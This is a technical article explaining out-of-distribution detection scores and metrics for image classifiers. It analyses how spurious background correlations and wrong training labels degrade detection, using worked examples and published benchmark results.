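# Out-of-distribution detection when training data contain spurious correlations and wrong labels

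## What a detector measures, and two ways training data can mislead it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of deciding whether an input belongs to any of the classes that a trained classifier can assign. A classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds gives one of those two labels to every picture, even a picture of a boat. A detector computes a score for each picture, compares it with a threshold and flags the boat so that a person or a back-up system can deal with it. The boat is an OOD input because it belongs to neither of the classifier's classes. An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution and the same classes as the training data.

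*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), dates the term "out-of-distribution detection" to 2017. Its examples are a food classifier that should reject a selfie and a self-driving car that should hand control to the driver when it meets an object absent from its training data. Other research communities study closely related tasks, such as novelty detection, anomaly detection and open set recognition. For ordinary image classification, open set recognition is the same problem with different benchmarking conventions.

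Researchers mostly test detectors on classifiers trained on clean, carefully curated data. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund point out in *A noisy elephant in the room* that benchmark designers take great care over the OOD test images but seldom discuss the training set. Two flaws in real training sets matter here. The first is a spurious correlation, a regularity that holds in the training data but doesn't define the class. For example, most waterbird photographs show water, so water predicts the label. The second is a wrong label, such as a landbird labelled as a waterbird. Each flaw lowers detection performance, and the two can reinforce each other.

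### Which changes a detector should flag

Test inputs can differ from training inputs in two ways. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but not which classes they belong to, while semantic shift introduces new classes. *Feed Two Birds with One Scone* (2023) illustrates both with a driving system trained in sunny weather. The system should still recognise a car in snow as a car. This is OOD generalisation, which means classifying known classes correctly in new conditions. If deer were not among its training classes, the system should also decline to classify a deer, which is OOD detection.

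The similar names cause much confusion. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *OpenOOD v1.5* that a blurry photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a detector that rejects it has made a mistake. Their benchmark includes a "full-spectrum" setting that counts such altered pictures as ID inputs, so a detector scores lower if it flags them. Yang and colleagues allow that a cautious operator, in medical imaging for instance, may want the system to reject any input that departs from the training distribution, even if it belongs to a known class. Here, OOD always means a new class.

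### From a picture to a decision

A neural classifier works in stages. Its layers turn the pixels of an image $x$ into a feature vector $\phi(x)$, often several hundred numbers long. A final linear layer turns the features into one number per class, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

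A detection score $S(x)$ is a number computed from one or more of these stages, higher for inputs that look ID. The detector accepts $x$ as ID if $S(x) \geq \lambda$ and flags it as OOD otherwise. Practitioners usually choose the threshold $\lambda$ so that 95% of ID inputs pass. This choice requires no OOD examples. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) stress this advantage in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, since nobody can list in advance everything a deployed system will meet. But the threshold then depends on the ID data, especially the ID inputs with the lowest scores.

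Most of the detectors discussed below are post-hoc, meaning they compute a score from an already trained classifier without changing its weights. This makes them easy to add to an existing system, but whatever the classifier has learned from bad training data also affects the score.

### Scores from the classifier's outputs

Output-based scores use the logits or the probabilities. The oldest is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*:

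$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_i p_i(x)$$

A classifier tends to give its top class a lower probability when the input is unfamiliar. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) presents ODIN, which refines this idea by dividing the logits by a large constant, the temperature, and changing the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the top probability. The pixel change tends to raise that probability more for ID images than for OOD images.

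The energy score of Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, skips the probabilities and works on the logits. With the temperature set to 1, the energy is $E(x) = -\log \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, and the score is its negative, so that higher again means more ID-like:

$$S_{\text{energy}}(x) = \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}$$

Suppose a three-class classifier gives one input the logits (4, 1, 0) and another the logits (1, −2, −3), which are the first set with 3 subtracted from each entry. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so both inputs get an MSP of 0.936, and no threshold on MSP can separate them. Their energy scores are 4.07 and 1.07, so an energy threshold of 2 would accept the first input and flag the second.

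Liu and colleagues show that the logarithm of MSP equals the largest logit minus the energy score. For the two inputs, this gives 4 − 4.07 and 1 − 1.07, both equal to −0.07. MSP therefore does not depend on the overall level of the logits. Liu and colleagues argue that this level is informative, because training raises the logit of the correct class on training inputs and so raises the energy score of those inputs.

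The argument is incomplete because the usual training loss for a classifier, the negative logarithm of the probability of the labelled class, also depends only on differences between logits. If the first class is the right answer, both inputs in the example have exactly the same loss. Minimizing this loss does not in itself require high logits on ID inputs and low ones elsewhere. Only experiments can show whether energy separates the two kinds of input in trained networks.

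MSP and energy can also both make an unfamiliar input look familiar. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that softmax probabilities over the known classes sum to one for any input. An input that resembles none of the classes can still fall well to one side of the boundary between them and receive a high MSP, while a real bird close to the boundary receives a low one. Energy can fail in the same way. Suppose the last layer has no constant terms, and an unfamiliar input's feature vector points in the same direction as that of the input with logits (4, 1, 0) but is twice as long. Its logits are then (8, 2, 0). MSP rises from 0.936 to 0.997 and the energy score from 4.07 to 8.00, so on both scores the input looks more familiar the further it lies in that direction.

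### Scores from the features

Feature-based scores go back a stage and ask how far the input lies from the training examples in feature space. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, compute the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how widely the features vary around those means and how they vary together. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

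$$S_{\text{Mah}}(x) = \max_c \; -(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance rescales each direction by its normal spread. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the class mean along the first feature has a squared distance of 4/4 = 1. The same 2 units along the second feature give 4/0.25 = 16, because training examples rarely lie that far from the mean in that direction.

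The formula assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution and that all classes have the same covariance. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that these assumptions lead to class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. The converse does not hold, because a softmax classifier can also work well on features that are not Gaussian.

Sun and colleagues avoid the assumption with a k-nearest-neighbour (kNN) score. They scale every feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, measure the distance from the test input to each training example, and keep the k-th smallest:

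$$S_{\text{kNN}}(x) = -\lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $z_{(k)}$ is the k-th nearest training example. They set k to 50 for a ten-class image dataset and to 200 for a hundred-class one. If k were 1, a single unusual training image could make an out-of-distribution input appear in-distribution.

The two scores differ in ways that matter when the training data are flawed. The Mahalanobis score uses the training labels to compute its class means, so a wrong label puts a picture into the wrong average. The kNN score does not use labels to measure distance, although the network that produced the features was trained on them. The kNN score also scales each feature vector to length one, which removes any information in the vector's length. In the example above, doubling the length of an unfamiliar input's feature vector does not change the kNN score, but the Mahalanobis score will eventually fall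 if the vector keeps growing.

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (Sastry and Oore, 2019) describes another feature-based detector. At many layers, the detector computes a Gram matrix, which measures how strongly the network's channels fire together. It then adds up how far these values fall outside the range seen in training for the predicted class.

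### How to grade a detector

Papers on OOD detection commonly report two metrics, AUROC and FPR95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Random guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector gets 100%. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positives, is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID inputs, so lower values are better.

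Suppose a test set of 20 ID and 10 OOD inputs, sorted from highest to lowest score, runs 18 ID, 4 OOD, 1 ID, 6 OOD, 1 ID. To accept 95% of the ID inputs, the threshold must be low enough to include 19 of the 20. Four of the ten OOD inputs score above that point, so FPR95 is 40%. AUROC is the fraction of the 200 possible pairs of one ID and one OOD input in which the ID input scores higher. The top 18 ID inputs each score higher than all ten OOD inputs (180 pairs), the nineteenth scores higher than six, and the last scores higher than none, so AUROC is 186 out of 200, or 93%.

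If the nineteenth ID input moves up past the four OOD inputs, AUROC rises only slightly, to 95%, while FPR95 drops from 40% to zero. A few ID inputs with unusually low scores can therefore raise FPR95 sharply while barely changing AUROC, which is a reason to check both.

The definitions above count ID inputs as the positives. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as the positives, so their FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs. In the original ordering, catching 95% of the ten OOD inputs means catching all ten, and the detector then wrongly flags two of the 20 ID inputs. Their FPR95 is therefore 10%, while FPR95 as defined here is 40%. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

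Hendrycks and Gimpel also distinguished between using MSP to detect OOD inputs and using it to detect ID errors, meaning ID inputs that the classifier gets wrong, such as a landbird it labels as a waterbird. A low score on an ID error is useful to anyone who wants a warning about every doubtful prediction, but it counts against the detector in a test of OOD detection because the misclassified landbird is still an ID input.

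### Birds, backgrounds and the correlation rate

The standard illustration of a spurious correlation is Waterbirds, a dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They cut birds out of one photograph collection and pasted them onto backgrounds from another. They labelled gulls, puffins, grebes and similar birds "waterbird" and all other species "landbird". *Just Train Twice* (2021) describes the water backgrounds as oceans and lakes, and the land backgrounds as bamboo and broadleaf forests.

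Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give the vocabulary for what happens in such data. They model an image as the product of two ingredients. Invariant features define the class and predict it in every environment: the shape of the beak, the claws, the plumage. Spurious features go with the class in the training data without defining it, and here that means the background. The correlation rate r is the share of a class's training examples that carry its usual spurious feature:

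$$r = P(\text{water} \mid \text{waterbird}) = P(\text{land} \mid \text{landbird})$$

At r = 0.5 the background carries no information about the class. The original Waterbirds training set has r = 0.95.

Two classes and two backgrounds make four groups. The majority groups, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, follow the correlation, while the minority groups, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, go against it. Sagawa and colleagues count only 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images. With r at 0.95, that implies roughly 1,060 waterbirds on water, 3,490 landbirds on land and 180 landbirds on water.

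Ming and colleagues divide OOD inputs by the same two kinds of feature. A spurious OOD input belongs to none of the classes but has a spurious feature from the training data, such as a boat on water. A non-spurious OOD input shares neither kind of feature with the training data, such as a cat indoors. The table also includes a waterbird in a car park as an example of generalisation.

| Input | What it is | Correct response |
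|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | ID, majority group | Accept, label "waterbird" |
| Waterbird on land | ID, minority group | Accept, label "waterbird" |
| Waterbird in a car park | Known class, new conditions (OOD generalisation) | Accept, label "waterbird" |
| Boat on water | Spurious OOD | Flag |
| Cat indoors | Non-spurious OOD | Flag |

The waterbird on land and the boat on water are the difficult cases. A detector has to accept the bird despite its unusual background and flag the boat despite its familiar one, so a score that relies heavily on the background will tend to get both wrong.

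### Wrong labels

Waterbirds also contains wrong labels. The script that assigned its labels searched for species names as strings of letters, and "Tern" occurs inside "Western". As *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) reports, the script therefore labelled the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood-Pewee, both landbirds, as waterbirds. Matching whole words lowers the share of waterbirds in the underlying photograph collection from about 23% to 21.1%. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports three mislabelled species. On either count, this error produces a noise rate η, the share of training labels that are wrong, of about 2% at most. Hand-labelled and web-scraped datasets can have much higher noise rates.

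Humblot-Renaux and colleagues distinguish three types of label noise. In all three, the wrong label is still one of the known classes. With uniform noise, every label has the same chance η of being wrong. With class-conditional noise, the chance depends on the true class. If 23% of the pictures in a dataset showed waterbirds, and 20% of waterbirds and 5% of landbirds had the wrong label, η would be about 8.5% overall. With instance-dependent noise, which describes most real annotation errors, the chance also depends on the individual picture. For example, annotators are more likely to mislabel a rare species or a distant, blurred bird.

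The meadowlark error is instance-dependent, since it affects every picture of a few species and no other landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues chose backgrounds to match the labels, so most of the mislabelled meadowlarks presumably appear in front of water, which matches the wrong label even though the birds live on land.

The standard way to train a classifier on such data is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the parameters θ with the lowest average loss ℓ over the n training examples:

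$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{ERM}} = \arg\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; (x_i, y_i))$$

Every example has the same weight in this average. In Waterbirds, the two minority groups together make up about 5% of it, and the 56 waterbirds on land about 1.2%. A classifier that used only the background would match 95% of the training labels but misclassify every minority image. The $y_i$ in the formula are the recorded labels, which may be wrong. If a meadowlark on a lake is mislabeled as a waterbird, predicting "waterbird" for it lowers the ERM loss as much as making the same prediction for a correctly labeled grebe.

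## How spurious correlations make unfamiliar inputs look familiar

Under ERM, any feature that helps predict the recorded label lowers the training loss. A classifier trained on Waterbirds therefore tends to use both the bird and the background. A photograph of an empty lake contains no bird, but its background alone can be enough to produce a high score.

### A worked example with invented numbers

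Suppose waterbirds and landbirds are equally common, and the background matches the class with probability r. Suppose also that the bird's own features, such as its beak and plumage, add 2 to the log-odds of the true class. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities, and independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. By Bayes' rule, a water background then adds

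$$b = \log\frac{r}{1-r}$$

to the log-odds of "waterbird", and a land background subtracts the same amount. The value of $b$ is 0 at r = 0.5, 0.85 at r = 0.7 and 2.20 at r = 0.9.

The logistic function $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ converts the total back into a probability. For the empty lake, the total is just $b$, and $\sigma(b) = r$, so the classifier labels the lake a waterbird with confidence r. For a waterbird on water, the confidence is $\sigma(2+b)$. For a waterbird on land, the evidence from the bird and the background conflicts, so the total is $2-b$ and the MSP is $\sigma(|2-b|)$.

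| Input | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water (ID, majority group) | 0.88 | 0.945 | 0.985 |
| Waterbird on land (ID, minority group) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Lake with no bird (spurious OOD) | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

At r = 0.7, a threshold of 0.73 accepts both birds and flags the lake. At r = 0.9, no threshold can do this, because any threshold that accepts the bird on land also accepts the lake. Minority inputs still make up 10% of the ID data, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs must accept some of them. The classifier also misclassifies the bird on land, since the background (2.20) outweighs the bird (2).

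The lake scores higher than the minority bird once $b$ exceeds half the bird's contribution, which happens here at r = 0.73. If the bird contributed 4 instead of 2, this would not happen until r = 0.88. A given correlation therefore does less harm when the classifier can recognise the bird more easily.

Switching to the energy score does not help in this example. If the two logits are plus and minus half the log-odds, the energy scores at r = 0.9 are 2.11 for the bird on water, 1.20 for the lake and 0.70 for the bird on land. The order is the same, with the lake still scoring higher than the bird on land. Zohrabi and colleagues show the same reversal in a toy dataset where the spurious feature biases the decision boundary.

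The example assumes that the classifier weighs its evidence perfectly and that a picture without a bird provides no bird evidence. Trained networks may violate one or both assumptions.

### Detection at different correlation rates

Ming and colleagues started this line of research with experiments in 2021. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, with empirical risk minimization (ERM) on three datasets, and varied the spurious correlation r by changing how often the spurious feature matched the class. They scored the test inputs with the energy score and averaged the results over four runs.

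The Waterbirds experiments used r values of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The spurious OOD inputs were land and water scenes from Places, the photograph collection that also supplied the Waterbirds backgrounds. The non-spurious inputs came from the standard test sets SVHN (photographed house numbers), LSUN and iSUN (both scenes).

The second dataset, ColorMNIST, contains handwritten zeros and ones on coloured backgrounds. Zeros usually appear on red or purple, and ones on green or pink. The spurious OOD inputs are other digits on the same four colours. Ming and colleagues give the correlation per colour, as 0.25, 0.35 and 0.45. Each digit has two usual colours, so these values appear to correspond to r = 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 as defined here.

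For the third task, the researchers trained the network to tell grey hair from other hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. Gender is the spurious feature, since 82.9% of the grey-haired people are men and 82.9% of the others are women, so r is about 0.8. Bald men serve as spurious OOD inputs because they have no hair colour to classify. The researchers also made a version with r = 0.7, but went no lower because too few training images would have remained.

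The table gives FPR95 in per cent, with standard deviations for the spurious inputs. The non-spurious figures are averages over three test sets.

| Training data | OOD inputs | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r ≈ 0.8 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious | 59.9 ± 12.4 | 74.2 ± 13.1 | – | 74.4 ± 12.5 |
| Waterbirds | Non-spurious | 19.2 | 37.4 | – | 51.3 |
| ColorMNIST | Spurious | 5.4 ± 1.8 | 13.5 ± 1.9 | – | 30.5 ± 10.4 |
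| ColorMNIST | Non-spurious | 0.2 | 0.4 | – | 7.6 |
| CelebA | Spurious | – | 70.2 ± 1.8 | 71.3 ± 4.1 | – |
| CelebA | Non-spurious | – | 12.1 | 13.9 | – |

The average FPR95 rises with r in every row, and spurious OOD inputs are harder to detect than non-spurious ones in every setting. Accuracy on ID inputs is a poor indicator of these detection failures. On ColorMNIST, ID accuracy stayed above 99.9% at all three correlation rates, while the share of spurious OOD inputs that the detector accepted rose from about 5% to 30%. On Waterbirds, ID accuracy fell from 96.9% to 94.7%.

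Ming and colleagues also checked which class the network assigned to the spurious inputs. On Waterbirds, it labelled 93.9% of the water scenes "waterbird" and 80.7% of the land scenes "landbird", so only 19.3% of the land scenes were labelled "waterbird". If the background had no influence, the share labelled "waterbird" would be the same for both kinds of scene, so the background clearly drives the label.

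The corresponding figure for CelebA is weaker evidence. The network labelled 86.5% of the bald men as grey-haired, but the test set has no bald women to compare them with. Bald men also tend to be older, so the network may have relied on wrinkles or other signs of age that go with grey hair.

### How far the data support the trend

The rise in FPR95 for spurious inputs on Waterbirds is the best-known result, but it has the weakest statistical support of the rises across the full range of r. Average FPR95 rises by 14.5 points between r = 0.5 and r = 0.9. With four runs per setting and standard deviations of about 12 points, the standard error of that difference is nearly 9 points. A t-test on these summary figures gives a p-value of about 0.15, so variation between runs could plausibly account for the whole rise. Between r = 0.7 and r = 0.9, FPR95 barely changes (74.2% to 74.4%), and AUROC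 falls only from 81.0% to 79.8%.

ColorMNIST shows a much clearer trend. FPR95 for spurious inputs rises by 8 points in the first step and 17 in the second, and the total rise is nearly five times its standard error. CelebA provides very little evidence, because r changed by only 0.1 and FPR95 changed by about one point, well within the variation between runs.

The Waterbirds data are more convincing for non-spurious inputs. FPR95 rises from 19.7% to 57.4% on iSUN, which is four times the standard error of the increase, and from 22.6% to 52.7% on LSUN, which is a little over three times. The rise on SVHN, from 15.3% to 43.9%, is less certain because the runs at r = 0.9 have a standard deviation of almost 24 points.

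At r = 0.5, background and label are uncorrelated, and the worked example gives the empty lake a confidence of 0.50, far below either bird. Yet on Waterbirds the detector accepted 60% of the spurious inputs at this setting, so such a correlation can't be the cause.

The more likely cause is that the test images closely resemble the training images. An empty Places scene differs from a Waterbirds picture mainly in having no bird. The detector accepted 74% of spurious inputs at r = 0.9, and it would probably have accepted most of those without any correlation. Ming and colleagues write that a higher correlation "severely worsened" detection of both kinds of OOD input. Their ColorMNIST results support this for spurious inputs, but on Waterbirds, familiar scenery seems to contribute more to the problem than r does.

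The worked example also puts the rise in FPR95 at too high a value of r. At r = 0.5, where the background gives no information about the label, the network classified 96.9% of the birds correctly. A feature that reliable would contribute about 3.4 to the log-odds, so the lake would not score higher than the minority bird until r reached about 0.85. In the experiment, FPR95 rose between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7 and then levelled off.

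Differences between individual birds could explain the early rise. A small or half-hidden bird adds much less to the score than the average bird, so an image of an empty lake can score higher at a lower r, and FPR95 depends on these low-scoring ID inputs. The levelling off may partly reflect the number of minority images. Their share falls from 30% at r = 0.7 to 10% at r = 0.9, so if the ID test images follow the same proportions, fewer of them lower the threshold. Both explanations are conjectures, and the runs vary so much that the levelling off may itself be noise.

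The example also makes detection on ColorMNIST look easier than it is. The detector accepted 30% of the spurious inputs at r = 0.9, even though accuracy was above 99.9%. With accuracy that high, the digit's shape should easily outweigh its colour, and a zero on green should still score far above a seven on red. One reason for the errors may be that the other digits partly resemble zeros and ones. A six has a loop much like a zero, and a seven has a long stroke much like a one, so colour and shape can point to the same wrong class.

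### Why non-spurious inputs get through too

The correlation rate r also affects how well a model detects a cat indoors, even though the image has neither a bird nor a familiar background. Much of this effect comes from changes in the model's confidence on ID inputs. In the worked example, the cat image contains no evidence for either class, so its confidence is 0.50 at every correlation rate. As r rises, confidence on the waterbird on land drops from 0.88 to 0.76 and then to 0.55, and the threshold has to drop with it.

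Real OOD inputs don't all score exactly 0.50. Suppose their log-odds follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, whatever the value of r. A threshold low enough to accept the waterbird on land would then also accept about 5% of these OOD inputs at r = 0.5, 25% at r = 0.7 and 84% at r = 0.9. The distribution of OOD scores is the same in all three cases, so the increase comes entirely from lowering the threshold.

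The Waterbirds results fit this explanation, at least between r = 0.5 and r = 0.7. The average FPR95 for non-spurious inputs almost doubled, from 19.2% to 37.4%, while the average AUROC hardly changed (92.8% to 92.5%), as would happen if scores fell for a small group of ID inputs. By r = 0.9, the average AUROC had also fallen, to 86.8%, so the overlap between ID and OOD scores had spread beyond a small group.

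The accuracy figures support the same conclusion. Accuracy fell from 96.9% to 94.7%, so errors grew from about 3% to 5% of ID inputs. Errors tend to have low scores, and the threshold may reject only 5% of ID inputs. At r = 0.9, there are about as many errors as the threshold may reject, so it can reject fewer correctly classified birds with low scores.

Some OOD scores probably rise as well. "Non-spurious" is a matter of degree, because a photograph of a street or a room looks more like a landscape than a house number does. At r = 0.7 the detector accepted 43% of the iSUN and LSUN scenes but only 26% of the SVHN house numbers, and Ming and colleagues attribute the gap to this similarity. A higher r makes such resemblances more harmful. In the worked example, a full water background contributes 0.85 at r = 0.7 and 2.20 at r = 0.9, so the same slightly water-like picture moves further towards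 "waterbird" at the higher r.

The logits also discard information that the features contain. Zohrabi and colleagues tested detectors for Waterbirds on the features of ResNet-50, a larger network that they did not retrain on the birds. The energy score accepted an average of 74.5% of the OOD inputs from SVHN, LSUN and iSUN, while the kNN score, computed from the same features, accepted none. The kNN score can reject a picture of a house number because it lies far from every bird picture in feature space, whichever side of the decision boundary it falls on.

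### Later measurements

A more recent result suggests that standard deviations of 12 points are not inherent to Waterbirds. *Going Beyond Conventional OOD Detection* (Regmi, 2024) reports an FPR95 for MSP of 60.4% on spurious inputs and 50.9% on non-spurious ones, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.2 points. Spurious inputs were again harder to detect, but the gap was much smaller than the 23 to 41 points that Ming and colleagues found with the energy score. The paper's main comparison does not vary r, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from the correlation.

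In 2025, Zohrabi and colleagues varied the strength of the spurious correlation in Waterbirds, comparing r = 0.5 with r = 0.9. They tested ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, with and without fine-tuning on the birds. Detection of spurious inputs generally got worse at r = 0.9, and output-based scores declined more than feature-based ones. The size of the training set can't explain the decline, since both versions contain 4,795 images, but the two minority groups together shrink from 2,398 images to 480.

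The experiment supports the direction of the 2021 result with more detectors and a second network. The size of the effect is harder to judge because the comparison is a bar chart without printed values for r = 0.5. At r = 0.9, with unmodified ResNet-50 features, the energy score had an FPR95 of 89.2% and an AUROC of 62.0% on spurious inputs. Both are worse than the 74.4% and 79.8% that Ming and colleagues measured at the same r with a fine-tuned ResNet-18, so the choice of network and training matters at least as much as r does over the range they tested.

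In another test, Zohrabi and colleagues kept only a few training images per minority group and used their own distance-based detector on features from CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. With the smallest groups, detection was slightly better at r = 0.9 than at r = 0.5. They attribute this to the r = 0.9 training set being larger overall, since it had nine majority images for every minority image. With four images per minority group, detection was better at r = 0.5. Comparing correlation rates can therefore be misleading if the amount of training data also changes.

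All of these measurements use images, but the spurious feature is not always the background. Zohrabi and colleagues also tested UrbanCars, where a classifier has to tell city cars from country cars. Two spurious features, the background and an object beside the car, each match the class in about 95% of the training images. Their OOD inputs contain a background and an object but no car.

Two spurious features make the problem much worse. In the worked example, an input with two matching features and no car would get a confidence of 0.997, while a car with one matching and one conflicting feature would get only 0.88. On UrbanCars, the measured AUROC of the energy score was 38.4%, so a scene without a car outscored a picture of a car more often than not. In the worked example, cars with two matching features would still outscore the scene without a car, so the AUROC would fall below chance only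 if the ID test set contained many cars whose background or object conflicts with their class.

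## How wrong labels blur mistakes and unfamiliar inputs

Nearly all the training labels in the experiments above were correct. Wrong labels harm detection in a different way, by making the classifier misclassify more ID inputs. Most detectors give these misclassified inputs much the same scores as OOD inputs, so a threshold low enough to accept a landbird mistaken for a waterbird also accepts many pictures with no bird in them.

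### The first broad study

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues carried out the first broad study of this problem in 2024. They chose image collections that have both careful labels and realistically bad ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same number in 100 fine classes, which are grouped into 20 coarse ones. Crowd workers had relabelled both. For CIFAR-10, 9% of the labels are wrong when each image gets the majority vote of three workers, 17% when it gets one worker's label at random, and 40% when it gets a wrong label if any of the three workers gave one. For CIFAR-100, the workers' labels are wrong for 26% of the images with coarse classes and 40% with fine ones. Clothing1M consists of product photographs from shopping websites. Its labels came from keywords in the surrounding text, and 38% of them are wrong.

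For each of these six real label sets, the researchers made two synthetic ones with the same noise rate η. For uniform noise, they picked images at random and gave each a different class, also chosen at random. For class-conditional noise, they kept the real number of mistakes between each pair of classes, such as cats labelled "dog", but chose at random which cats got the wrong label. Comparing real with class-conditional noise tests whether it matters which images are mislabelled, and comparing class-conditional with uniform noise tests whether it matters which classes get mixed up.

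With the four clean label sets, this makes 22 label sets. On each, the researchers trained three kinds of network (a ResNet-18, an MLP-Mixer and a compact transformer) from three random starting points and saved each one at two stages of training, for 396 classifiers in total. They applied 20 post-hoc detectors to every classifier and tested them on seven OOD datasets: handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, satellite images, food, household products and a few unrelated classes from ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. Their main results use the median AUROC across the seven datasets. The test labels were always clean.

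Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found that even the mildest label noise, with 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, lowered the median AUROC across all models by more than 5%. The drop tended to be larger on the OOD datasets that had been easiest with clean labels, so noise narrowed the gap between easy and hard datasets.

### How errors enter the AUROC

Much of the damage follows from simple arithmetic. In the comparison that defines AUROC, a classifier with accuracy $a$ gets the random ID input right with probability $a$ and wrong with probability $1-a$, so

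$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a)\cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{error}}$$

Here $\text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}}$ compares only correctly classified ID inputs with OOD inputs, and $\text{AUROC}_{\text{error}}$ compares only misclassified ID inputs with OOD inputs. If the two values are 0.92 and 0.50, the overall AUROC is 0.90 at 95% accuracy and 0.75 at 60% accuracy. The scores within each group have not changed, so the 15-point drop comes entirely from the larger share of errors.

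The identity is exact for any score and any single OOD dataset, but not for medians over several datasets. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured both parts. For MSP, the median AUROC on ID errors was around 50%, or chance, regardless of the classifier's accuracy. For all 20 detectors, the rank correlation between accuracy and this part of the AUROC was below 0.2. A more accurate classifier therefore helps MSP by making fewer errors, but the remaining errors are as hard to tell from OOD inputs as before. Only four detectors, all using the network's features, reached a median AUROC of at least 60% on ID errors.

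This result makes sense because MSP measures the top class probability, which is low when the evidence is split between classes. That tends to happen both for inputs the classifier gets wrong and for inputs that belong to none of the classes. MSP is better at catching errors than at catching unfamiliar inputs. The same is true of 16 of the 20 detectors, including energy and kNN, although the difference was less consistent for kNN.

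FPR95 can worsen even more than AUROC. At 60% accuracy, errors make up 40% of ID inputs, so a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs can reject at most an eighth of the errors. If OOD inputs have the same distribution of scores as the errors, the detector accepts at least 87.5% of OOD inputs. Under the same assumption, the minimum is 50% at 90% accuracy. At 95% accuracy there is no minimum above zero, because the threshold could reject every error.

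Earlier researchers saw detection improve with accuracy and concluded that improving the classifier was a good way to improve the detector. The identity explains this pattern and its limits, since anything that changes the two parts can break the pattern. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 ResNet-50 classifiers that differ only in how they were trained, and reports that accuracy is an unreliable guide to detection. Noisy labels can also lower the error part. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (Mao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a training method for noisy labels under which the error part fell from about 71% to 50% while the number of errors also fell.

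### Why uniform noise should be harmless in theory

Accuracy also does not fully explain the 2024 results. At a given noise rate, real, class-conditional and uniform noise led to comparable accuracy but different detection performance. By the identity, the difference must come from the scores, although theory predicts no damage for uniform noise with MSP.

Let $p_i(x)$ be the true probability that input $x$ belongs to class $i$, out of $K$ classes. Uniform noise leaves a label alone with probability $1-\eta$ and changes it to each of the other $K-1$ classes with probability $\eta/(K-1)$. The recorded label is $i$ if the true label was $i$ and survived, or if the true label was another class and changed to $i$. The probability $q_i(x)$ of recording class $i$ is therefore

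$$q_i(x) = (1-\eta)\,p_i(x) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}\,\bigl(1-p_i(x)\bigr) = \left(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\right)p_i(x) + \frac{\eta}{K-1}$$

This is a straight line in $p_i(x)$ that slopes upwards when η is below $(K-1)/K$, which is 90% for ten classes. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) uses the same relation to prove that a classifier can tolerate uniform noise up to that limit.

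The same line applies to every class and every input, so the most probable class stays the most probable, and inputs keep their ranking by top probability. With ten classes and η = 0.4, for example, a top probability of 0.95 becomes 0.57 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.38. All the scores fall, but the AUROC and FPR95 of an ideal MSP detector do not change, because they depend only on the order of the scores.

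The argument assumes that the network's outputs on OOD inputs move along the same line. Training does not guarantee this, because no training image is OOD. The argument also does not apply to the energy score, because the usual loss does not determine the overall level of the logits.

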